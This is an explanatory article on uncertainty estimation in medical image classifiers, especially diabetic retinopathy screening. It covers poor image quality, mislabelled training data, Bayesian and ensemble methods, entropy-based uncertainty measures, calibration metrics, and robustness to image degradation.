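# Uncertainty Estimation in Clinical Image Classifiers under Poor Image Quality and Mislabelled Training Data

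## What goes wrong with clinical images and their labels?

A diagnostic image classifier is a program that assigns a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, skin photograph, pathology slide or photograph of the eye, to a diagnosis or a grade of disease. Its developers train it on many thousands of images, each with a label recording what a human reader or another source took the image to show. Training automatically adjusts the program until its outputs fit the labels. A classifier can fail because an image is too poor to show the disease or because some of the training labels were wrong. Bayesian uncertainty estimates, which measure how much to trust each output, are one proposed way to notice such failures.

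Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina at the back of the eye caused by diabetes, is a useful running example. Screening programmes photograph the retina through the pupil, and a reader grades each photograph on a five-step scale: no retinopathy, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In the proliferative stage, fragile new blood vessels grow. The earliest sign of the disease is the microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a vessel wall. When an image is shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, a microaneurysm may fill a single pixel or less, so slight blur can erase it.

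### Training and testing a classifier

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, describe how they trained and tested a Google system that grades retinopathy from photographs. The classifier is a neural network, a long series of calculations controlled by millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes a photograph's pixel values and produces a number between 0 and 1 for each grade. Usually these numbers add up to 1 and serve as class probabilities, such as 0.10 for no retinopathy, 0.25 for mild, 0.55 for moderate, 0.08 for severe and 0.02 for proliferative. Training compares the network's probabilities for a photograph with its recorded grade, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that grade more probable. Krause and colleagues trained the network on more than 1.6 million photographs, used another 3,737 to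 choose settings such as the image size, and measured the result on 1,958 photographs of people who appeared in neither set.

Nothing in the procedure checks the label. If the file gives "mild" for a healthy eye, the network moves towards "mild".

A screening clinic usually wants to know only whether the patient should see a specialist. A common rule is to refer anyone with moderate disease or worse. The clinic can add the probabilities of the three upper grades, which total 0.65 in the example, and refer the patient when the total passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more disease but also sends more healthy people to hospital.

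*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a reference guide to validating image-analysis software, lists the usual measures of performance. Accuracy is the share of all images that the classifier gets right. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of disease-free cases that it clears. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises sensitivity and specificity over every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a random diseased case scores higher than a random disease-free one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Quadratic weighted kappa measures how far two sets of grades agree beyond chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the grades, so a two-step error counts four times as much as a one-step error.

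Accuracy alone can mislead when most images have the same label. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) used 88,702 retinal photographs from EyePACS, an American screening network, released through the competition site Kaggle. About 73% are labelled "no retinopathy", so a program that always gave that answer would be about 73% accurate but would detect nobody with the disease.

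### How images become poor, and how often

In retinal photography, light passes through the pupil on its way into the eye and again on its way out. A narrow pupil lets too little light through, and a cataract, a clouding of the eye's lens, blurs the light in both directions. Photographs also suffer when patients blink or move, when operators get the focus or exposure wrong, and when dust on the camera lens leaves spots.

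Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, screened 875 patients of a German diabetes hospital without widening their pupils with drops. They used IDx-DR, which has US approval to detect retinopathy autonomously. Staff could not get an image from 92 patients (10.5%), and the software rejected the images of 228 more (26.1%). Only 32% of patients with pupils under 3 mm received a diagnosis. Practice also seemed to matter, as one medical student's share of rejected images fell from 46.9% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8% after a gap of 196 days. Small pupils and clouded eyes also account for most of the failures in *The scanning CONfoCal Ophthalmoscopy foR DIAbetic eye screening (CONCORDIA) study paper 2*, where 12 of 34 unassessable eyes had pupils under 3 mm.

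Pathology slides vary with each laboratory's staining, and CT images vary with radiation dose, reconstruction method and contrast timing. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres, in which classifiers' AUC fell by 0.05 on average when they were applied to images from another manufacturer's scanner or another protocol. Such images may look excellent to a radiologist but still differ from the training images. This is a separate problem from blur, though it can do similar harm.

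Published rates of unusable retinal images range from almost none to more than a third. Bawankar, Shanbhag and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity and specificity of automated analysis of single-field non-mydriatic fundus photographs*, tested a Bosch camera and algorithm at six Indian centres and counted 1,084 of 1,128 images (96.1%) as acceptable. The study excluded anyone whose very small pupil or clouded eye prevented a good photograph, which favours a high rate. Images were counted as unacceptable when the algorithm returned "inconclusive". Its designers had tuned its thresholds to put 10% to 20% of test cases in that category, so it probably includes doubtful diagnoses as well as poor images.

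The Kaggle photographs look far worse, but how much worse depends on who is judging. Leibig and colleagues cite a figure of about 10% ungradable by UK national standards. In *Reproduction study using public data*, Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2019) cite an estimate that 75% are gradable, so 25% are not. Voets, who is not an ophthalmologist, then graded the photographs using a written guide and found 19.9% ungradable. In *Evaluation of Retinal Image Quality Assessment Networks in Different Color-spaces*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2019) had two experts sort 28,792 of the photographs into Good, Usable and Reject, and the experts put 19.2% in Reject. All these figures concern one pool of photographs, so most of the spread must come from differences in the grading standard rather than in cameras or patients.

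The standards for image quality differ in substance. Fu and colleagues rejected photographs that could not support a full diagnosis of eye disease in general, including glaucoma, even where signs of retinopathy were visible. The NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme asks, among other things, that the centre of the macula lie more than two disc diameters from the image's edge and that fine vessels be visible there. Under its rules, however, an inadequate set of images still receives a referral grade if it shows disease serious enough for referral. The rejection rate also depends on how middle categories are treated. Another 22.4% of Fu's photographs were graded only "Usable", and a stricter reader who rejected those too would reject 41.6% of the collection. Readers differ even when they use the same scale. *The Assessment of Retinal Image Quality Using a Non-Mydriatic Fundus Camera* reported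 a kappa of 0.65 between raters of image quality.

The reported share of patients with ungradable images can double depending on who is counted. Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, report that 159 of 1,357 adults at a Liberian outpatient clinic (11.7%) had no gradable eye. They had already excluded 232 people whom they could not photograph adequately, 198 of them because of dense cataract alone. Including those people raises the share to about 25%. Even without them, 35% of the 80 participants with known diabetes, the group that retinopathy screening is for, had no gradable eye.

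Poor images are also more common among patients with severe disease. Fu and colleagues counted 353 Rejects among 648 photographs with proliferative retinopathy (54%), against 3,739 among 20,601 with no retinopathy (18%). A likely reason is that proliferative disease can cause bleeding inside the eye. Hunfeld and colleagues saw the same tendency, with no image obtained from 37% of 63 patients with severe disease in the left eye. A study that excludes ungradable photographs therefore loses many of its sickest patients.

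### How labels become wrong

A label is usually one person's opinion, often formed quickly. Each Kaggle photograph has a single grade. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reviews 60 papers and lists fatigue, distraction, uneven expertise and data-entry errors among the causes of wrong labels. Studies have found that readers disagree with each other, or with their own earlier readings, at rates from 5% to 40%.

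Even specialists' labels contain errors. Krause and colleagues had three retina specialists grade photographs separately and then discuss every disagreement until they reached consensus. Compared with that consensus, each specialist alone had found only 74% to 82% of the cases of moderate or worse retinopathy, with a specificity of 99%. A majority vote of the three found 88%. When three general ophthalmologists voted on the same photographs, their errors came mostly from missed microaneurysms (36%), artefacts such as dust spots that resemble lesions (20%), and confusion between a microaneurysm and a small haemorrhage (16%). Some disagreements had no right answer because the written definitions did not specify the border between two grades, so the specialists had to agree on one themselves.

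A label can also be correct for the patient but wrong for a particular image. EyePACS readers grade three photographs of an eye together, and Krause and colleagues assigned that single grade to each photograph, including any with the lesion outside the frame.

In the largest collections, software extracts the labels from the reports that radiologists wrote at the time, and nobody reads the images again. CheXpert, with 224,316 chest X-rays, got its labels this way. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi (2026) used the language model GPT-5.4 to re-read 24,434 reports from CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans. The model's labels matched 96.4% of the 439,812 existing labels. A radiologist reviewed 97 of the disagreements and agreed with the model in 72. If those 97 are typical, between 2% and 3% of the original labels misstate the report. This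 kind of check cannot find anything on the scan that the report itself missed.

Label noise means wrong labels in a dataset, and the noise rate, ε, is the share of labels that are wrong. Where the errors fall also matters. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes this with a transition matrix, a table T whose entry T<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that an image of true class i carries label j. Under symmetric noise with c classes, an image has the correct label with probability 1 − ε, and each wrong label has the same probability, ε/(c − 1). Under asymmetric noise, some wrong labels are more likely than others. Under instance-dependent noise, the probabilities vary from image to image, even within one class. The numbers below are illustrative, for three grades and a noise rate of 20%.

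| Type of noise | True grade | Labelled none | Labelled mild | Labelled moderate or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | None | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Symmetric | Mild | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Symmetric | Moderate or worse | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Asymmetric | None | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Asymmetric | Mild | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Asymmetric | Moderate or worse | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Instance-dependent | Mild, clear photograph | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
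| Instance-dependent | Mild, blurred photograph | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.09 |

If clear and blurred photographs are equally common, the average of the last two rows equals the asymmetric row for mild disease. Counting errors by grade would therefore not distinguish the two situations, even though in one of them the errors are concentrated among the blurred photographs.

Errors in real retinal labels look asymmetric and instance-dependent. In Krause's study, 157 of the 193 disagreements between the ophthalmologists' vote and the consensus were a single step apart, and the specialists missed disease far more often than they reported disease that was absent. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) equates symmetric noise with labellers assigning labels at random. Experimenters like symmetric noise because it is easy to produce and control. Wei and colleagues found that few medical studies simulate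 instance-dependent noise.

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) simulates labelling errors by training a network on correct labels and using its second choice for an image as the wrong label. But it draws each image's chance of being mislabelled at random around the chosen noise rate, so hard images are no more likely to be mislabelled than easy ones. The benchmark also includes naturally noisy datasets, such as retinal photographs with grades from both community health workers and an expert consensus.

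### Three faults that look alike

A poor image at test time makes one patient's result unreliable. It does not change the network, and the clinic can retake the photograph or send the patient to a doctor.

A poor image in the training set may still have a correct label, for instance because the reader could see the lesion in another photograph of the same eye. The network is then trained to associate "moderate" with pixels that do not show the lesion. Voets and colleagues worried that a network might learn from the image defects themselves. This is a reasonable concern because more than half of the proliferative photographs are in the Reject category, so blur is associated with severe disease, even though it does not help a doctor diagnose it. However, performance did not improve when Voets and colleagues trained only on gradable photographs.

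A flawless training image can still have the wrong label. Training on that label shifts the model's parameters in the wrong direction. This can affect predictions for every later patient, including those with excellent images, and retaking a patient's image will not correct the error.

Wrong labels in the test set distort a classifier's measured performance without changing the classifier itself. When Krause and colleagues gave their network sharper images and scored it on mild or worse retinopathy against a majority vote, the AUC barely changed. Against the consensus grades, it rose from 0.952 to 0.984, an improvement that the weaker majority-vote labels had hidden. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) raises the same concern about language models that extract reference labels from radiology reports, since their mistakes affect the measured performance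 of any classifier tested against those labels.

In hospital archives, poor photographs are also more likely to be mislabelled, because blur that hides a microaneurysm from the network also hides it from the person labelling the image. Researchers can study each fault separately by blurring clean images or flipping labels at random, but the resulting data lack this correlation between image quality and label errors.

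## How does a Bayesian classifier compute its uncertainty?

A single network's class probabilities are a poor guide to whether its answer is reliable. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) show in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that a network may assign an input to one class with probability 1 even when the input is far from anything in the training data. Other networks could fit the same training data just as well and put that input in a different class. A Bayesian classifier combines the predictions of many such networks and includes their disagreement in its uncertainty estimate.

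### Averaging over possible networks

Bayesian methods treat a network's parameters, also called weights, as unknown quantities. A prior, p(w), states how plausible each setting of the weights w is before training. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the training data D to give the posterior, p(w | D), which favours settings that explain the labels well. The predictive distribution for a new image x is the average prediction over the posterior:

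p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Suppose 70% of the posterior probability lies on networks that give a photograph a 0.9 chance of showing moderate retinopathy, and 30% on networks that give it a 0.2 chance. The averaged probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real classifier. The posterior itself contains a second integral:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

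The denominator covers every possible setting of the weights, and no formula gives its value for a network with many layers. Trying every setting is also infeasible, because even with only two candidate values for each of a million weights, there would be 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> networks to try.

Practical methods therefore draw a modest number of networks, S, and average their predictions:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σ<sub>s</sub> p(y | x, w<sub>s</sub>)

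The difficulty is choosing networks that represent the posterior fairly. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys the options. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of sampling methods, would eventually draw from the true posterior, but it requires a great deal of computation. Researchers have used it mainly as a reference, and found that approximations requiring less computation often differ from it substantially.

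### Four ways to get several predictions

Monte Carlo dropout is the easiest Bayesian approximation to adopt. Dropout began as a way to stop networks from fitting their training data too closely. At each training step, it switches off a random selection of the network's units, each of which computes one intermediate number. Practitioners normally switch every unit back on for testing. Monte Carlo dropout instead keeps switching units off at random during testing, runs the same image through the network many times, and averages the resulting class probabilities.

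Gal and Ghahramani justified the method in Bayesian terms by showing that ordinary dropout training approximately fits a distribution over weights to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model of unknown functions. Each random pattern of dropped units is a draw from that distribution. The method needs no retraining if the network was trained with dropout, and the passes can run in parallel.

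Dropout only produces variants of one solution, whereas training networks from different random starts tends to produce quite different solutions. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that dropout tends to underestimate uncertainty about the model, especially on unfamiliar inputs. The size of the estimate also depends on the dropout rate, which developers may have chosen for other reasons.

Stochastic variational inference learns how uncertain each weight is. Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Calibrated Bayesian Deep Learning for Explainable Decision Support Systems*, use the common version, in which every weight has its own normal distribution with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Each training step draws a set of weights from these distributions, runs a batch of images, and adjusts every μ and σ to reduce this loss:

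loss = −E<sub>q</sub>[log p(D | w)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

Here q is the learned distribution over weights. The term on the left falls as networks drawn from q fit the labels better. The term on the right penalises differences between q and the prior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Minimising the sum brings q as close to the posterior as its simple shape allows.

Xu and colleagues drew five sets of weights per training step and 80 for each prediction. They prefer this method to dropout because it learns a separate spread for every weight. But treating the weights as independent normal variables ignores how they depend on each other, and q still centres on one solution. Gillis and Trappenberg give the two methods the same middling rating for calibration and for detecting unfamiliar inputs, so learning separate spreads has not brought a clear general advantage.

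A deep ensemble is a simpler method in which developers train several networks, often five, from different random starting weights and average their predictions. It needs no prior or posterior, and its inventors presented it as non-Bayesian. Others later argued that it approximates the Bayesian average rather well because its members reach different solutions. Ensembles generally outperform dropout and variational inference in benchmarks, although Gillis and Trappenberg note that the advantage narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated.

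Test-time augmentation, a common non-Bayesian alternative, keeps one network fixed and changes the image, for example by flipping, rotating, cropping or brightening it. *A Review of Uncertainty Estimation and its Application in Medical Imaging* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a system by Ayhan and colleagues that applies it to retinopathy. If small changes to a photograph move the answer from "mild" to "moderate", the original answer was uncertain. The method doesn't show what other networks would have predicted, so a network that makes the same mistake on every altered copy will appear certain.

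| Method | What changes between predictions | Training | Networks' worth of parameters stored | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units are off | One run | 1 | One pass per random pattern |
| Variational inference | Weights drawn from learned distributions | About twice the cost of one run | 2 | One pass per draw |
| Deep ensemble of M networks | The whole network | M runs | M | M passes |
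| Test-time augmentation | The image | One run | 1 | One pass per altered copy |

An ensemble of five therefore takes a lot of computation to train, but may be quicker to run in the clinic than 80 draws from a variational network. Medical researchers seem to have chosen their method for convenience. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* (Loftus, Shickel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 studies, 24 of them on medical imaging, and found that Monte Carlo dropout was the most common method.

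### Confidence, entropy and mutual information

All these methods leave the classifier with a collection of class probabilities for one image. Write p<sub>c</sub> for the averaged probability of class c. The simplest summary is maximum softmax confidence, named after the softmax function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities:

confidence = max<sub>c</sub> p<sub>c</sub>

*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) classes this as an ad hoc measure. The measure needs only one network but works equally well on averaged probabilities.

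Predictive entropy takes all the classes into account:

H(p) = −Σ<sub>c</sub> p<sub>c</sub> ln p<sub>c</sub>

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class is equally likely. Its unit is the nat when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and its maximum for five retinopathy grades is ln 5, or 1.609 nats. The earlier example, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.25, 0.55, 0.08 and 0.02, has a confidence of 0.55 and an entropy of 1.19 nats.

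With two classes, confidence and entropy always rank cases in the same order, but with more classes the rankings can differ. Xu and colleagues derive the range of entropies possible at each level of confidence. At a confidence of 0.9, entropy is lowest, at 0.325 nats, when the remaining 0.1 all goes to one other class. It rises to 0.464 nats when the 0.1 is spread evenly over four other classes.

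Mutual information isolates the disagreement between the sampled networks. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

MI = H(p) − (1/S) Σ<sub>s</sub> H(p<sup>(s)</sup>)

Suppose two sets of models estimate the probability that a patient needs referral. Every model in set A gives 0.5. In set B, half give 0.9 and half give 0.1.

| Quantity | Set A | Set B |
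|---|---|---|
| Averaged probability of referral | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predictive entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average entropy of the individual models (nats) | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0 | 0.368 |

Confidence and predictive entropy are the same for both sets of models. Mutual information is higher for B because its models confidently predict opposite classes, while each model in A gives the two classes about equal probability.

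### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

Researchers usually interpret the two parts of predictive entropy as different kinds of uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual models represents aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data and would remain however many training examples there were. Mutual information represents epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the model itself and should shrink as relevant examples accumulate. On this interpretation, set A's photograph might be too blurred to classify reliably, so the clinic should take another. Set B's might show an unusual eye, so the developers should collect more images of similar eyes.

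Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the arithmetic but reject this interpretation. They consider a learner that knows nothing about a case, so that every probability of disease from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. All its uncertainty should be epistemic, but the formulas give 0.50 nats of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.19 of epistemic (converted from the paper's bits). This epistemic figure is about half that of set B, even though set B's models have narrowed the answer to two values. Mutual information is highest when half the models are sure of disease and half are sure of its absence, so Wimmer and colleagues conclude that it measures conflict more than ignorance.

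Their experiments showed the same problem in trained networks. They tested ensembles of ten networks and a Laplace approximation, which samples weights around a single trained network, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). In three of the four combinations of method and dataset, the aleatoric estimate fell as the training set grew from 1% to 100% of the available images. It should not have fallen, because the images themselves were no clearer. Total uncertainty behaved fairly sensibly, and most of the odd results were in how the formulas divided it.

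Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran a larger test in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, using ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. For each of twelve methods, including dropout and deep ensembles, they ranked the images by aleatoric estimate and again by epistemic estimate. The correlation between the two rankings was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are also rare in the training data, but they put the unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less. The two estimates were therefore largely measuring the same thing.

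Other tests gave similar results, with some variation between methods. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2022) found that ensembles separated aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty best, but that aleatoric estimates were unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that neither the entropy formulas nor a rival approach separated them, and advises against relying on the split in high-stakes settings without testing it thoroughly in those settings.

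One response is to change the formula. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes measuring uncertainty one class at a time, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts a version based on variance. If p is a model's probability for the class, and the averages run over the models, then:

total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

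For set A the two parts are 0.25 and 0, and for set B they are 0.09 and 0.16. One advantage of variance over mutual information is that it stays the same when the models' predictions all shift by the same amount. Two models that give 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.020 nats, and two that give 0.8 and 1.0 have 0.075, but the variance is 0.01 in both cases. The objection about ignorance still applies, though, because variance is also highest for outright conflict. The variance of p is 1/12 for the learner that knows nothing and 1/4 for models split evenly between 0 and 1.

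Measures of disagreement also miss errors that all the models share. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) shows that the models' divergence from a reference other than their own average equals mutual information plus a "systematic gap" between that average and the reference. When every model makes the same mistake, mutual information is zero and the gap accounts for the whole error. Wrong training labels could plausibly cause this, since every member of an ensemble normally learns from the same labels.

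Defenders of the entropy formulas mostly make modest claims for them. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) agrees that the two-way division is incoherent as researchers use it. It treats mutual information as an estimate, sometimes a bad one, of how far uncertainty would fall with unlimited new data. Yet mutual information beat predictive entropy at choosing which examples to label next, even in experiments where predictive entropy was the better estimate of that long-run fall. The paper explains that mutual information better tracks how much the next few labels will teach the model, which is what matters when choosing them. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) also keeps mutual information for its theoretical basis and practical success, but accepts that the two kinds of uncertainty often cannot be cleanly separated.

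The reply argues persuasively that mutual information can be useful without being a pure measure of epistemic uncertainty. But its success in choosing examples to label does not show that a clinic can use the split to tell a bad photograph from a gap in the training data, and the benchmark correlations suggest that it often cannot. A clinic that only wants to know which results to send to a doctor can use confidence or predictive entropy without settling this dispute.

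### Judging an uncertainty signal

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of correct answers. Of all the predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

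ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub>/N) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

Here n<sub>b</sub> is the number of predictions in group b and N is the total. The figures below are for an imaginary test on 1,000 photographs.

| Confidence group | Photographs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
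| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.030 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.77 | | **0.070** |

This classifier is overconfident by seven percentage points on average. The result depends on where the group boundaries fall, because an overconfident group and an underconfident one can cancel out when merged. An expected calibration error (ECE) reported without its grouping rule is therefore hard to compare with another.

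The accuracy-rejection curve shows whether a classifier's mistakes are concentrated among its most uncertain cases. Evaluators rank the cases by uncertainty, remove a growing share from the uncertain end, and plot accuracy on the rest. In the imaginary test, accuracy is 77% on all the photographs, 82.5% without the 200 least confident cases, and 90% without the 500 least confident. A clinic would use uncertainty in the same way, with a doctor reading the rejected cases.

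ECE depends on the size of the confidence values, while the curve depends only on their order, so a classifier can do well on one and badly on the other. The program that labels every Kaggle photograph "no retinopathy" would have an ECE of almost zero if it always assigned a confidence of 0.73, which is roughly its accuracy. But with the same confidence for every case, rejecting cases could improve accuracy only by luck.

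Conversely, a classifier can be poorly calibrated but still give its errors the lowest confidence. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 cases right, with a confidence of 0.99 on those and 0.95 on the 20 it gets wrong. If all 100 cases fall in one confidence group, the ECE is 0.18, but removing the 20 least confident cases removes every error.

Temperature scaling, a standard correction for poor calibration, divides a network's raw scores by a single number, chosen on separate data, before converting them to probabilities. This can greatly reduce ECE without changing any predicted class. For a single network with two classes, it also leaves the ranking of cases unchanged, so the accuracy-rejection curve does not change.

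The curve depends on both the quality of the uncertainty estimates and the classifier's accuracy before any rejection. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found that two methods were clearly better than the rest at giving wrong answers higher uncertainty than right ones, but lost that advantage on the rejection test because they were less accurate overall. Most other methods, including dropout and deep ensembles, predicted errors about as well as the confidence of one ordinary network. In screening, accuracy can also rise because the cases left after rejection are mostly healthy, so sensitivity should be reported alongside the curve.

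Xu and colleagues try to improve uncertainty estimates during variational training by adding a penalty that depends on whether a prediction is correct and whether its confidence exceeds 0.9. The penalty pushes correct predictions towards high confidence and low entropy, and wrong ones towards low confidence and high entropy. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the training label, so a wrong label reverses the penalty. After training, they divide the raw scores of confident predictions by one number to sharpen them, and those of unsure predictions by another to flatten them.

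The main measure of the result is accuracy versus uncertainty (AvU), the share of predictions that are either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain. On chest X-rays showing pneumonia, COVID-19 or no disease, the penalty raised AvU from 0.43 to 0.90 and accuracy from 95% to 97%. The additional scaling raised AvU to 0.95. These figures probably overstate the improvement. A classifier with 95% accuracy and an AvU of 0.43 must be correct but uncertain on at least 52% of all cases. Lowering uncertainty for every case would correct much of that without improving how the cases are ranked. The three classes also came largely from different image collections, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

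The retinopathy results support this caution. On 367 test photographs, the penalty raised AvU from 0.68 to 0.76 and accuracy from 80% to 81%. Average entropy fell from 0.34 to 0.19 nats for correct predictions, but also from 0.85 to 0.65 for wrong ones. The gap between these averages, which Xu and colleagues had used as a measure of success on the X-rays, shrank from 0.51 to 0.46, and it shrank in all four of their retinopathy training set-ups. They set the gap aside for this experiment, arguing that limited, unbalanced training data made it unreliable. They reported neither ECE nor an accuracy-rejection curve, and the curve would have shown whether the penalty made errors easier to find.

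## How much does diagnosis suffer when the image is degraded?

Poor image quality may lower a classifier's accuracy by only a percentage point or two, or it may make the classifier miss most cases of disease. The loss depends on the type and severity of the degradation and on the network used. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately degrade good images, with a smaller amount from images that were poor to begin with.

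### The standard experiment

Researchers train a classifier on good images and measure its accuracy on good test images. They then degrade copies of the test images in one way, at several strengths, and measure accuracy at each. The patients, labels and network stay the same, so any fall in accuracy must come from the degradation.

Each kind of degradation is a simple calculation on the pixel values. Blur replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each pixel, and the typical amount is the same across the image. Poisson noise varies with brightness, and speckle noise imitates the grain of an ultrasound scan. Impulse noise turns scattered pixels black or white. JPEG compression discards fine detail to save space, and pixelation imitates an enlarged small image.

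In *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) ran the experiment on 12 public datasets covering nine kinds of medical image. They matched the faults to each kind of image, such as air bubbles for pathology slides and black corners for skin photographs. Each fault has five strengths. A brightening fault, for example, might multiply brightness by 1.1 at the lowest strength and 1.9 at the highest. They chose these settings separately for each dataset, so "strength 3" has no fixed meaning across datasets or studies.

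The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentages correct in each class, over all datasets, faults and strengths.

| Network | Good images (%) | Degraded images (%) | Points lost | Relative loss (AlexNet = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7 | 62.9 | 15.8 | 100 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4 | 56.2 | 19.2 | 166 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 20.4 | 148 |
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 14.6 | 114 |
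| ViT-B/16 | 78.9 | 72.0 | 6.9 | 60 |

Accuracy on good images was a poor predictor of accuracy on degraded ones. AlexNet, DenseNet121 and ViT-B/16 were within about one percentage point of each other in accuracy on good images but almost 13 points apart on degraded ones. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which compares patches from across the image, while the other four networks scan the image with small filters.

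The last column follows a common convention in this field. For each fault, it divides the error that a network gains by the error that AlexNet, an old network used as a yardstick, gains over the same five strengths:

relative loss = 100 × Σ<sub>s</sub> (E<sub>s</sub> − E<sub>clean</sub>) / Σ<sub>s</sub> (E<sub>s</sub><sup>AlexNet</sup> − E<sub>clean</sub><sup>AlexNet</sup>)

Here E<sub>s</sub> is the balanced error at strength s. The raw accuracies are easier to interpret than the average of these ratios, because the ratio for a fault that barely affects AlexNet has a tiny denominator and can dominate the average. This is why VGG16 scores worse than AlexNet in the last column although it lost fewer points, and why ResNet50 scores worse than DenseNet121.

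### Why errors lean towards missed disease

Suppose a microaneurysm fills one pixel and is 30 grey levels darker than the retina around it. After a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel, it is less than 5 levels darker, because the blur averages each pixel with its neighbours and gives the pixel itself only 16% of the weight. Random noise of 10 levels would then hide it. A haemorrhage 20 pixels across stays almost as dark at its centre after the same blur, and it covers about 300 pixels, so averaging over them removes most of the noise.

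The signs of early diabetic retinopathy are small lesions that blur can hide, so a mildly diseased retina can look like a healthy one in a blurred photograph. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2025) describes this behaviour in NaIA-RD, a system that helps general practitioners grade retinal photographs at the University Hospital of Navarre in Spain. Its disease classifier can return a negative result when the retina is barely visible, but it still returns a positive if it detects a single haemorrhage in a poor photograph. A positive result from a poor photograph is therefore more informative than a negative one. NaIA-RD uses a separate network to refer patients whose central photograph is ungradable.

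Endoscopy provides the clearest measurements on images that were actually poor. In *Challenges in Implementing Endoscopic Artificial Intelligence*, Jong, Jaspers and colleagues (2025) studied Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Using about a thousand high-quality images taken by experts, they trained a classifier to detect neoplasia (early cancer or the abnormal tissue that precedes it). For each of 117 other patients, they picked a good, a moderate and a poor video frame of the same place in the gullet. The poorer frames were blurred or badly lit, or showed a gullet that had not been cleaned or expanded enough.

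| Frame quality | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 85 | 67 | 0.83 |
| Moderate | 62 | 78 | 0.80 |
| Poor | 47 | 83 | 0.71 |

The classifier missed 15% of neoplasia on good frames and 53% on poor ones, where its false alarms fell by about half. Overall accuracy could therefore rise even though the classifier missed more neoplasia. If 5% of patients had neoplasia, accuracy would be 68% on good frames and 81% on poor ones.

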